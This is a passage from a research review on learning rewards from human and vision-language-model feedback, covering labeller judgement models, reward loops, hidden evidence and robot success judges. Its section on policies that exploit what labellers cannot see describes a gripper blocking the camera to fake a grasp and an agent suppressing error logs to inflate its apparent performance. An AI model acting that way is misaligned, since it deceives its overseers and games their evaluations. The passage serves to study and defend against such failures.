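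People may instead judge a clip by how far it departs from the best possible play, which Knox and colleagues call its regret. Their grid-world experiment used a 10 × 10 map where a delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Fifty people learned the rules, with rewards expressed in dollars, and made 1,812 usable comparisons. The table shows how well each account predicted these comparisons.

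| Account of how people choose | Cross-entropy loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits people's choices better than summed reward does, although neither predicts individual choices very precisely. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. The task had no loop that gained reward overall, since a coin on the road at most cancelled the penalty for driving over it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people judge clips, but it does not test what happens when a task contains a trap.

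People may also judge whether the agent is improving. MacGlashan and colleagues asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green ones. In the first two attempts, the dog was preset to walk through the green squares, take a safe detour or take the best route, depending on the volunteer's group. In the third attempt, every dog took the safe detour, and the researchers looked at the feedback volunteers gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

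| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Walked through green squares | 9.8 |
| Took the safe detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People rewarded the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. A fixed reward for that step can't match both reactions. This pattern is also useful for teaching, because it encourages a poor learner to take a better route and later pushes it towards the best one.

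In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two assumptions that teachers might make about a learner, either that it tries to collect as much reward as possible or that it takes each reward as a comment on the action it just took. People's feedback fitted the second assumption better in both experiments, one with isolated actions and one with a learner that changed over time. A teacher who means "good step" may not notice that the agent can earn the same praise again by going back and repeating the step.

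The maze shows how much these readings matter. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step, plus 10 at the exit, and the agent is at the wall.

| What the labeller judges | First step of the correct route | Pushing against the wall | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible approach, ignoring retreats | 0 | 0 | Stepping out and back earns 1 each time. |
| Visible approach, subtracting retreats | −1 | 0 | Leaving is still best overall but looks bad at first. |
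| Summed true reward | −1 | −1 | Clips tie until one shows the exit. |
| Regret | 0 | −1 | Every correct step beats every wrong one. |
| Improvement on current behaviour | Positive at first, 0 once learned | 0 at first, −1 once the route is learned | Old and new labels disagree. |

The last row assumes that the agent can find its way once it leaves the wall. When steps are scored by regret, a step in the wrong direction gets −2, because the agent wastes that step and the one it needs to come back. A labeller who judges by regret therefore helps the agent a great deal, but has to know the route.

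### Using these judgements as a reward

If people judge by regret but the program treats their labels as judgments of summed reward, the reward model learns something close to the regret scores in the table. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake would be harmless if the model learned the scores exactly. The best action in every state would score 0 and all others would score less, so no loop could have a positive total. Potential-based shaping produces the same scores when each state's potential is the best return available from it, which may explain why agents sometimes learn faster from human labels than from the true reward.

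However, a learned reward model contains errors, and its offset is arbitrary. Adding 1.5 to every score in the maze makes a correct step worth 1.5 and a wrong step worth −0.5. The agent then earns 1 per round trip by stepping back and forth, so it has no reason to leave.

Knox and colleagues measured such loops in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with synthetic regret-based labels. They compared two agents that used the same learned scores. One added up future scores, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and the other took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the loop with the highest total score predicted which agent did better. A loop with a positive total kept the first agent from finishing, which hurt it when the best policy was to finish and helped when the best policy was to continue. If every loop had a negative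 total, that agent always finished.

These results don't show how common profitable loops are, because a run with equal performance may still have had one. When the compared clips included steps after the end of the task, each with a true reward of zero, the highest score in each state moved closer to 0. Knox and colleagues warn that even with these steps, the learned scores are often arbitrarily biased towards or against finishing. Choosing the highest-scoring action avoids loops caused by the offset, but works only if the labels reflect regret. With labels based on visible approach, the same rule would keep the agent near the wall.

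Feedback that depends on the agent's current behaviour needs a different remedy. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH, which uses each piece of feedback to make the action more or less likely and never stores it as a reward. They compared it with TAMER, an earlier system that learns a reward from feedback, on a small wheeled robot. After many quick rewards for staying still in front of a ball, the robot stayed. A later single reward for staying made the TAMER robot drive off, because one reward was less than its model predicted. Under COACH, the same reward would have made staying more likely.

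COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, but the trainer was one of the researchers. It is also guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on poor behaviour whether people's feedback expresses reward, the correct action or improvement. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

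Comparisons may be less prone to this problem than ratings, because a labeller compares two clips with each other rather than with a memory of the agent's earlier play. Christiano and colleagues also trained their Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 labels, which would discard outdated praise. We can't infer from either point how much the problem affects current preference learning.

Ibarz and colleagues cite the work on COACH as evidence that people are bad at shaping rewards. That work also argues that people's feedback follows sensible teaching strategies, and that algorithms go wrong by treating it as a fixed reward. The reward pits are consistent with both explanations. Developers should tell people to judge only outcomes if people shape rewards badly, but should change the algorithm if it misreads good feedback.

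There is little controlled evidence on misleading states. The Atari explanations rest on single runs, and the dog experiment measured feedback without training anything on it. The grid-world study comes closest, but its labels were synthetic and its loops arose accidentally from fitting rather than from the task design. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy can stall near an overrated output, but it doesn't show how often labellers cause such overrating. A direct test would have people train agents in two mazes with equally long routes to the exit, where the route in only one maze first leads away from it. The learner and the number of labels would be the same in both.

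## What happens when people cannot see whether the task succeeded?

Even a labeller who knows what the agent should do may not be able to tell from a clip whether the agent did it. The consequences depend on where the missing evidence is.

| Where the evidence is | Example | What the labeller probably does |
|---|---|---|
| In the clip, but small or brief | Two clips of a robot arm with slightly different joint positions | Guesses, calls a tie or skips the pair |
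| Outside the camera's view or the clip's time span | A gripper that blocks the view of the object it should be holding | Fills the gap with an assumption |
| Not visible in any video | The torque in a robot's joints, or how hard a hand presses | Judges without it |

These problems can't show up in studies that use synthetic labels, because nobody watches a video to produce those labels. The evidence has to come from the much smaller number of studies with human labellers.

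### Differences that are hard to spot

Q\*bert is the best-known suspected case. Human labels failed there, and Christiano and colleagues thought confusing clips might be the reason. In each 1.7-second clip, a labeller had to notice which blocks changed colour and whether the character jumped off the side or ran into an enemy. The researchers told labellers to play each game for five minutes first, because short clips often don't show what a game is about.

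The clips contained enough information, since synthetic labels for clips of the same length worked. If the clips caused the failure, people must have missed what was on the screen. The better result with human labels in 2018 makes this explanation less likely, although the agents in that study also had demonstrations. Labellers in the first study could press a "can't tell" button, so comparing how often they pressed it in each game would be a simple test.

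The evidence is clearer for robot arms. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on ten earlier tasks so that it could adapt to a new one after few comparisons. When they tried this with people, many of the pairs people were asked to compare looked identical. The program chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and these tended to be close calls. In theory, close calls are the most informative comparisons, but only if the labeller can tell which option is better.

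Hejna and Sadigh responded by letting people skip pairs and by choosing more pairs at random. One expert then trained simulated arms to close a window and a door. PEBBLE failed completely on the window but made some progress on the door, probably because an arm can shut a door by slamming into it. A shortage of labels, rather than poor visibility, could explain the failure on the window, because PEBBLE also failed to learn useful policies from synthetic labels when Hejna and Sadigh gave it a twentieth of its usual number.

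The same expert skipped fewer pairs and answered more accurately when the clips came from the pretrained method, which is a better sign that visibility mattered. The pretrained agents moved towards objects earlier, so their clips differed in ways a person could see. How hard it is to see success therefore depends partly on what the policy already does.

Some inaccuracy in the feedback is tolerable. In another test, four people each made 48 comparisons to teach a simulated arm to reach a target. Performance declined only when a person's comparisons agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. Because the test had only four people, the 75% threshold is a rough guide.

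### Labels that do worse than a coin toss

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, report much lower accuracy for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen to a target orientation. They found that 60% of the human labels contradicted the true reward in one set of recordings, pen-human, and 55% did in the other, pen-cloned.

Someone choosing clips by coin toss would contradict the true reward on half of the pairs. Poor visibility can therefore raise the contradiction rate to 50%, but no higher unless something also makes people favour the clip with the lower reward. A rate above 50% is stronger evidence of such a preference when there are more labels. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 60% would be two standard errors above chance and 55% only one. With 1,000 labels, both rates would be clearly above chance.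 Ties could also raise the rate above 50% without any systematic preference for worse clips, if a pair with equal true rewards counts as a contradiction whenever a person picks a winner.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues interpret the contradictions as noise and conclude that poor labels limit their method on these tasks. They also flipped synthetic labels at random for a simulated four-legged robot, and performance dropped as the error rate approached 50%. This shows that noise can do harm, but not that the pen labels were noisy in the same way. If 60% of labels are wrong at random, a reward model fitted to them will tend to learn the opposite of the true reward, and reversing every label would improve the data. A policy that followed such a reward should fail, but their policies scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned.

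One explanation is that the labels had little influence. Offline policies stay close to the recorded behaviour, and on the pen tasks this method includes a term for imitating the recorded actions. Offline learners also did fairly well on some Meta-World tasks even when the reward was zero everywhere.

The other explanation is that people were judging by a different but sensible criterion. Suppose the pen rests near its target throughout one clip, while in the other it starts far away and the hand turns it skilfully. The first clip can earn more total reward, but many people would prefer the second. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found a similar difference between reward and preference in its grid world.

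People's expectations about the agent can also change their labels. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a labeller chooses between a short path and a longer one. The short path is better if the trained agent will follow it perfectly, but the longer one is better if the agent is likely to make a mistake on the short one. In a human study, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. Two labellers who see the same clips equally well may therefore disagree about them.

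Further experiments could test whether people made errors or judged by a different criterion. One experiment would train the same learner on the original labels, reversed labels and random labels. If reversed labels worked best, the originals were mostly wrong, and if all three worked equally well, the labels hardly mattered. Another experiment would have two people label the same pairs. If each contradicts the true reward 60% of the time through independent random errors, they will agree on only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of pairs. People who share a criterion would agree much more often.

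### How a policy can exploit what people cannot see

Labellers may be confident and wrong when the evidence of success is outside the camera's view. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the early experiments, gives the standard example. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which only made it look as if it was holding the object. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because people preferred clips that looked like a grasp and training made such clips more common.

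Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of failure mathematically. They assume that a labeller sees part of an attempt, forms a belief about what happened, and compares attempts by the return they expect under that belief. Standard reward learning ignores this step. Even with unlimited comparisons, it learns how good an attempt looks,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B(\xi' \mid o(\xi))\, G(\xi')$$

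where $\xi$ is the attempt, $o(\xi)$ is what the labeller sees of it, $G$ is the true return, and $B$ is the probability the labeller gives to each attempt $\xi'$ that might have produced that view. (As usual, the learned return also has an arbitrary offset.)

The simplest example is an agent that installs software while people judge it by reading a log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1. The agent can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a set of programming tools that needs the driver. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 6 because people dislike being misled.

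Suppose an agent gets 1 point for installing a driver, then loses 5 if its CUDA installation visibly fails or 6 if it hides the failure. After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver is installed, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. A labeller who thinks these two explanations are equally likely expects a return of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 6) = -2$. A visible failure has a return of $1 - 5 = -4$. Hiding a failure therefore makes it look 2 points better to the labeller, although it is actually 1 point worse.

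The next table gives the average returns for this case and for one where CUDA rarely works and the labeller is very suspicious.

| Behaviour | True return (CUDA works 50% of the time) | How it looks with 50% suspicion | True return (CUDA works 10% of the time) | How it looks with 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
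| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy shows its errors, but hiding them earns a higher learned reward. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy gains by making people overestimate its performance. The learned reward stops favouring hiding once the labeller believes, with probability above $5/(5+r)$, that an uninformative log conceals a failure, where $r$ is the extra penalty for a hidden failure. This threshold is about 83% when $r = 1$ and 50% when $r = 5$.

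The second case shows that a labeller can be too suspicious. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, but a suspicious labeller assumes the agent hid a failure. The learned reward therefore favours an installation that will probably fail, because it leaves a clear log. The agent avoids looking dishonest but loses 3.5 points of true return. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work happened, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

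They prove that at least one of these two failures must occur whenever what happened fully determines what the labeller sees and the policy that looks best isn't the best. How good a policy looks equals its true return, plus the amount by which people overestimate it, minus the amount by which they underestimate it. So if a policy looks better than the true optimum but has a lower true return, people must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the optimum.

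In the early robot experiments, the simulated pendulum often went off the side of the screen. Christiano and colleagues told labellers that a visible upright pendulum was better than one they couldn't see, so hiding the pendulum had no advantage over balancing it in view. The instruction didn't cover how to compare a fallen pendulum with one off the screen, and if the labeller answered "can't tell", the program discarded the pair. An agent that was going to fail anyway may therefore have been no worse off leaving the screen.

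### When knowing people's beliefs is enough

A program can credit the right behaviour if it accounts for what the labeller believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the gripper as an example. If the labeller praised a clip because they thought the gripper was holding the ball, the program should treat the praise as evidence that holding the ball is good, and should not reward hovering in front of it.

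Lang and colleagues tested this idea in four versions of their installation examples, using a simulated labeller and giving the program that labeller's beliefs. Standard reward learning missed the best policy in all four, while the version that accounted for beliefs found it in three. The researchers consider one of those three successes lucky, because the labels didn't contain enough information to guarantee it.

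Even when the labeller's beliefs are known exactly, their feedback can fail to determine the true return. In the example above, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the labeller thinks these two possibilities equally likely, their feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. An average of 10 could mean that both are worth 10, or that success is worth 0 without suppression and 20 with it. An agent trained on the second pair of values will suppress errors, and more comparisons of logs can't show which pair is correct. In a second example, where the agent chooses between brief and detailed logs, the feedback does determine the true return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also prove that in such cases a small mistake about the labeller's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred return.

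Lang and Forré give a more general condition for when this ambiguity disappears. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the hand is at the ball" and "the hand is holding the ball", and that a person's rating of a clip is

$$\text{rating} = \sum_f (\text{believed strength of feature } f) \times (\text{value of feature } f)$$

Suppose that in every clip from one camera, the labeller believes either that the hand is both near the ball and holding it, or that it is neither. The ratings then determine only the sum of the two features' values. If that sum is 10, all of it could come from holding the ball, or all of it from being near the ball. Rating a clip from the side that clearly shows the hand near the ball but not holding it would separate the two values. The ambiguity disappears when the labeller's beliefs across all clips linearly span the combinations of features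 that can really occur. The beliefs don't all have to be correct, but the program has to model them accurately.

This last requirement is the main obstacle, since nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model can be enough if it is able to represent everything the true model can, and they suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model. Their work is theoretical, and they leave experiments for later.

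The same issue arises when the missing evidence comes after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people add the reward they see to the reward they expect to follow. Under this assumption, an agent can infer people's goals regardless of what they believe about the future. This result is more encouraging than the one for hidden errors, but it concerns unseen future events and doesn't help when a labeller misjudges what is happening in the clip itself.

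### Matching the remedy to the missing evidence

Letting people skip pairs works when they know they can't tell which behaviour is better. Suppose half of the pairs look identical and people judge the other half with 95% accuracy. If they guess on the identical pairs, their overall accuracy is 72.5%, just below the level at which Hejna and Sadigh's results declined. If they skip those pairs, accuracy is 95% but there are half as many labels. However, behaviour that is always hard to judge then gets no labels, so the reward model's scores for it will be arbitrary. Skipping also doesn't help with the gripper case, since a labeller who thinks they saw a grasp has no reason to skip.

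Longer clips help when people need more context. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed time to work out what was happening in short clips, and that beyond a certain length the time per judgement grew in proportion to the clip. They tried to use the shortest length at which this was true. But all seven Atari games used the same clip length, which may have been too short for Q\*bert in particular. Tests with synthetic labels can't show which length is best for people, because the program that produces the labels doesn't need time to understand a scene. In one such test, Yang, Hsu and colleagues varied the length from 25 to 200 steps on simulated walking robots, and average scores only ranged from 763 to 809.

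The natural way to fix a bad camera angle is to add visual information. OpenAI solved the gripper problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. A second camera should help in a similar way, and would also help models that judge robots from video. However, OpenAI added the lines after someone had noticed the trick, and they dealt with only one blind spot in one task. Even with a second camera, a policy might find a position that misleads people from both angles, and labellers need longer to watch two views.

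The evidence for written reasons is weaker. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated vehicle driving around obstacles, along with reason tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained the reward model to predict both the preferences and the tags. They then trained the policy on a hand-written task reward plus the learned reward multiplied by a weight. The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the goal without a collision.

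| What the reward model trained on | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| Preferences, with a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| All of these | 78.3 | 73.3 |

Reasons helped, but the penalty helped at least as much and needed no extra work from labellers. Three people who compared the resulting routes without knowing which policy produced them reached a similar conclusion. At a weight of 0.2, they preferred the policy trained with reasons 67% of the time and the one trained with the penalty 82% of the time. The routes and obstacles were visible, so the experiment doesn't test whether reasons help when evidence is hidden.

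Labellers can't mention something they didn't see when they give their reasons. A person fooled by the gripper would write that it had grasped the ball. But this reason would still be useful, because it gives the program information about what the labeller believed, which Lang and Forré's method needs. Nayak and colleagues didn't use their tags this way.

Forces and torques have to be measured with a sensor. In the early robot experiments, the reward model received the agent's actions as well as its observations, so it could in principle have learned to penalise large torques, but the human labels contained no information about them. The researchers could drop the torque penalty, but a developer who cares about wear on a real robot needs one. The developer can measure torque and subtract a hand-written penalty from the learned reward, so that people judge only what they can see. Nayak and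 colleagues similarly combine a written reward with a learned one.

A sensor that measures success directly helps more, because it provides the true reward, so people only have to judge how the agent should behave along the way. Lang and colleagues mention a cheaper compromise, in which people evaluate a few attempts with full information and many more with partial information.

Sensors can also be less accurate in some places than in others. Hejna and Sadigh used two cameras and printed markers to tell a real robot arm where a block was. With their method, the block ended up an average of 19 cm from one target and 6 cm from another. They think the second target was easier because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table.

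## How reliably do vision-language models judge robot success?

Training one robot policy can take thousands of attempts, and a person or a program has to decide whether each one succeeded. A person watching every attempt soon becomes the slowest part of the experiment, so researchers increasingly use video judges, which are vision-language models that score attempts from images or video. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a judge that takes about a quarter of a second per attempt and costs roughly 19 cents in computing per thousand attempts.

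A video judge is a reward model that is usually frozen. Human judgement enters through its training data, and nobody corrects its scores afterwards as the policy changes.

### How a video judge works

The judge receives the instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and usually 4 to 32 frames from the recording. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova et al., 2023) treats judging success as a yes-or-no question about the images and trains a model on human labels. Newer judges give more detailed answers. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) trains a model to rate progress from 1 (nothing relevant changed) to 5 (the final state meets every requirement). *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trains one to estimate progress at every frame, along with the probability of success. The model also predicts which of two videos shows the task done better, much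 as a labeller does in RLHF.

Progress scores seem to be better than success labels for training. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that, in simulation, policies learned almost as fast from a judge's progress scores as from the true reward, but much more slowly from a judge's success labels.

Some researchers prompt a general model without training it further. Others train a specialised judge, which is difficult because large robot datasets contain mostly successes. RoboReward created failed examples by cutting successful videos short and by changing their instructions, so that a video of a pepper going into a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. People checked the test examples but not the 45,000 training examples. Robometer played videos backwards and paired them with the wrong instructions. It also used real failures, which need no progress score if the model only has to learn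 that a success is better.

### Results on the 2026 benchmarks

Two further benchmarks test judges that other people built. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (ROBORMBENCH; Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) keeps each video the same and rewords the instruction without changing its meaning.

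| Test | Attempts | Measure | Best specialised judge | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 2,831 | Average error on the 1–5 scale (lower is better) | RoboReward 8B, 0.665 | GPT-5 mini, 0.691 |
| FailBench | 2,197 | Balanced accuracy | Guardian, 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 77% |
| RoboJev, familiar robot | 268 | Balanced accuracy | RoboJev, 95.2% | GPT-6 Astra, 93.3% |
| RoboJev, unfamiliar settings | 459 | Balanced accuracy | RoboJev, 78.2% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 79.1% |
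| Robometer, unfamiliar settings | 976 | Ranking score | Robometer, 0.64 | GPT-5 mini, 0.19 |
| RoboRMBench, hardest rewordings | 834 | Attempts with contradictory verdicts (lower is better) | RoboReward 4B, 8.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16.4% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 50%. The ranking score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a score of 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

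Chen used the newest general models in these tests, which also include Claude Opus 5.5. These models received only four frames per attempt, while RoboJev received ten plus the final view from any extra cameras, so the small differences between them and RoboJev don't show which is better.

### Which tasks are hard to judge

Vision-language models judge success well when it depends on an object visibly moving and badly when it depends on physical contact. In FailBench, the best score on attempts to assemble parts on a task board was 60%, and the average over all judges was 52%, barely better than guessing. On a set of real tasks with grasping and positioning errors, the best score was 95%.

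But success at contact tasks isn't always hard to judge. Chen's test included 80 attempts at inserting a ring onto a peg or unclipping a cable, and both GPT-6 models judged 96.3% of them correctly. These models are newer than those in FailBench, and it is easier to see whether a ring is on a peg than whether a small part is fully seated. The size of the visible difference between success and failure probably matters more than whether the task is called insertion.

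Small objects cause a similar problem because the evidence may occupy only a few dozen pixels of a wide shot. Navasardyan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to mark the region that would show the outcome, then judge the video cropped to that region. Its average rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping removes distractions but does not make contact easier to recognise, and the gain was only 2 points on the assembly attempts, compared with 11 in one simulated set.

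Extra cameras don't always solve occlusion. In one attempt, from one angle a gripper seems to hold some grapes, but two other views show them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B, the best open model in the benchmark, received all three views and judged the attempt a success. People make the same mistake with a single camera, but the model also had the two views that showed the grapes on the table.

A judge that gets only a few frames can easily miss brief events. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *SOLE-R1* that all the judges they reviewed made this error and also gave undeserved credit for near misses, such as an object close to its target or lined up with it.

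The benchmarks probably understate how much trouble judges have with near misses, because they exclude many such attempts. FailBench drops attempts that its sources rated as nearly complete, suboptimal or partly successful. Chen had a person label 200 videos shared by robot hobbyists and researchers, and dropped the 65 whose outcome was unclear. A policy in training produces many attempts like these, and the judge has to score them all.

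There is less evidence on tasks with several stages. RoboReward was designed for short tasks, and Chen reports that long ones such as stirring and folding remain hard. Robometer was tested on detecting failures in a small sample of about 14 attempts per task. Its F1 score, which accounts for missed failures and false alarms, was 0.94 for moving a banana and 0.58 for folding a towel.

Models scored lower on unfamiliar robots and camera views, but the cause isn't clear. RoboJev's accuracy fell by 17 points between Chen's two test sets. Chen had not trained GPT-6 Astra on either set, yet its accuracy fell by 15 points, so the second set may simply be harder. Navasardyan and colleagues found no sign that the type of robot arm determined accuracy.

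The wording of the instruction can also change the verdict. In the hardest rewordings, Jeung and colleagues turned a description of an action into a description of the final state, or the reverse. For 30% of the attempts, GPT-5.1 then rated the same video a success under one wording and a failure under another. The share of individual rewordings that changed the verdict was lower, at 10%, because each attempt had about nine rewordings and one contradiction was enough for the attempt to count.

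These contradictions matter when a judge has to choose between attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same average error, but Flash-Lite gave contradictory scores on 61% of attempts. When each model picked the best of 20 attempts, Sonnet's choices had an average true progress of 3.98 and Flash-Lite's 3.22, compared with 3.16 for a random choice. Training one small model with a penalty for scores that changed with the wording cut its contradictions from 20% to 6%.

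### A bias towards success

Navasardyan and colleagues read Gemma-4's reasoning on attempts it had judged wrongly and found that it tended to treat uncertain cases as successes. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, yet the model's reasoning describes a clearly visible apple inside the bowl. In another, the model labels the attempt a success even though its reasoning raises and never settles the question of whether a toy is in the drawer or just at the drawer. Its reasoning was also longer for wrong answers than for right ones, so too little reasoning on the hard cases doesn't explain the errors.

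This evidence comes from a small, informal sample of one model's mistakes, so it illustrates the bias but doesn't measure its size. *FailBench* also includes judges with the opposite bias. The specialised judge RoboFAC-7B correctly labelled all 30 failures in one set, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

*VLAW* (2026) reports the same tendency to mistake failures for successes in a small judge model trained for one robot project. The researchers began counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, rather than whenever it answered "yes". This substantially reduced false successes.

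### Are specialised judges better or worse?

RoboReward 8B beats every general model on its own benchmark, but in FailBench it scores 62%, behind Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and the general model it was built from. The data, the measure or the mix of tasks could explain the difference between the two results.

The data explain much of it. The next table compares the balanced accuracy of three specialised judges with that of the models they started from. "Familiar" attempts come from sources or a robot that the judge's developers used for training or for their own benchmark. The averages for RoboReward and for Guardian's familiar sources are based on the scores Navasardyan and colleagues published for each source.

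| Judge | Familiar: judge | Familiar: starting model | Elsewhere: judge | Elsewhere: starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 80% | 57% | 60% | 64% |
| RoboReward 8B | 70% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| RoboJev | 95% | 88% | 78% | 79% |

Training improved two of the judges on familiar attempts but none of them on unfamiliar ones. For Guardian, a specialised failure detector, FailBench closely reproduced the developers' published scores on familiar data, so a faulty test set-up is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement on unfamiliar attempts.

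*RoboReward*'s own results show the same pattern. Most of its benchmark consists of successful demonstrations and failures manufactured from them by the same procedure that produced the training data. Training reduced the 8B model's error by 0.23 on that part, but by only 0.08 on the rest, which contains natural successes and failures from real policies. In a separate experiment with the 4B model, leaving the manufactured failures out of training raised the overall error from 0.85 to 1.45 but barely changed the error on the natural attempts (0.80 against 0.81). The same caution applies to RoboReward's steadiness under rewording, because Jeung and colleagues built their test from RoboReward's benchmark.

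A judge's results also depend on the measure used. Rating a 3 as a 4 adds only one point to the total used for average error, but it may put the attempt on the wrong side of a pass mark. FailBench includes 100 clips from RoboReward's own benchmark, all rated 2, 3 or 5. On those clips, Gemini 3 Flash scored 86% and RoboReward 8B scored 71%.

Robometer shows the effect most clearly. On Chen's unfamiliar attempts, its balanced accuracy was 60%, 18 points below GPT-6 Astra's. But the probability that it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure was 0.82, close to GPT-6 Astra's 0.86. Robometer ranks attempts fairly well, and much of its low accuracy comes from a badly chosen success threshold. The threshold is a serious problem if the judge's verdict ends the episode, but a smaller one if training uses only the relative scores.

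The mix of tasks may explain some differences between benchmarks, but it can't explain why specialised judges score lower than the models they were trained from, since both were tested on the same tasks. FailBench took one set of attempts only from the strongest policy in its source, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% on them. Chen used attempts from seven policies in the same source, and GPT-6 Astra scored 93%. A strong policy's failures are probably harder to spot, but Chen also tested newer models.

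A strong general model is therefore the safer starting point for a new robot or a new kind of task. A specialised judge is worth using when someone has tested it on attempts from the same set-up.

### What judging errors do to training

The same error rate is much more harmful when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts, and a judge recognises every success but passes 20% of the failures. The judge rewards 50 successes and 190 failures, so about four in five rewarded attempts failed. The table gives this share for other cases.

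| True success rate | Judge passes 20% of failures | Judge passes 5% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 49% |
| 20% | 44% | 17% |
| 50% | 17% | 5% |

A stricter pass mark reduces false successes, but it usually also rejects some true ones. Suppose it lowers the share of failed attempts judged successful from 20% to 5% but rejects 30% of real successes. If only 5% of attempts truly succeed, about 58% of rewarded attempts are still failures.

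The harm depends on how researchers use the verdicts. If they train the policy to imitate the accepted attempts, four-fifths of its examples show failures. Reinforcement learning tolerates random errors better. A success always earns the reward and a failure earns it one time in five, so succeeding still earns more reward on average. But if all 190 false successes are the same kind of failure, that failure earns as much as succeeding, and the policy starts out doing it almost four times as often as it succeeds.

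*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) suggests that false successes can be worse than no signal. The experiment, in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, added simulated rewards for following instructions to an agent that already explored deliberately. When the agent was sometimes rewarded for instructions it had not followed, it learned more slowly than it did without instruction rewards.

Training with rewards from a video judge has nevertheless worked on real robots. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained an arm on two tasks with three sources of reward and tested each trained policy 20 times.

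| Source of reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Liang and colleagues then compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward 4B on a different robot arm. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, where the judge also determined when to move on to the second stage, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

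All these robots started with a policy that sometimes succeeded. Schroeder and colleagues tested judges on the harder problem of training from random movements, with the judge as the only source of reward, on 40 tasks in simulation and on a real robot. The robot reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks with their own judge, SOLE-R1, and on 7 with GPT-5. With Robometer or RoboReward, it almost never succeeded outside a few tasks in Meta-World.

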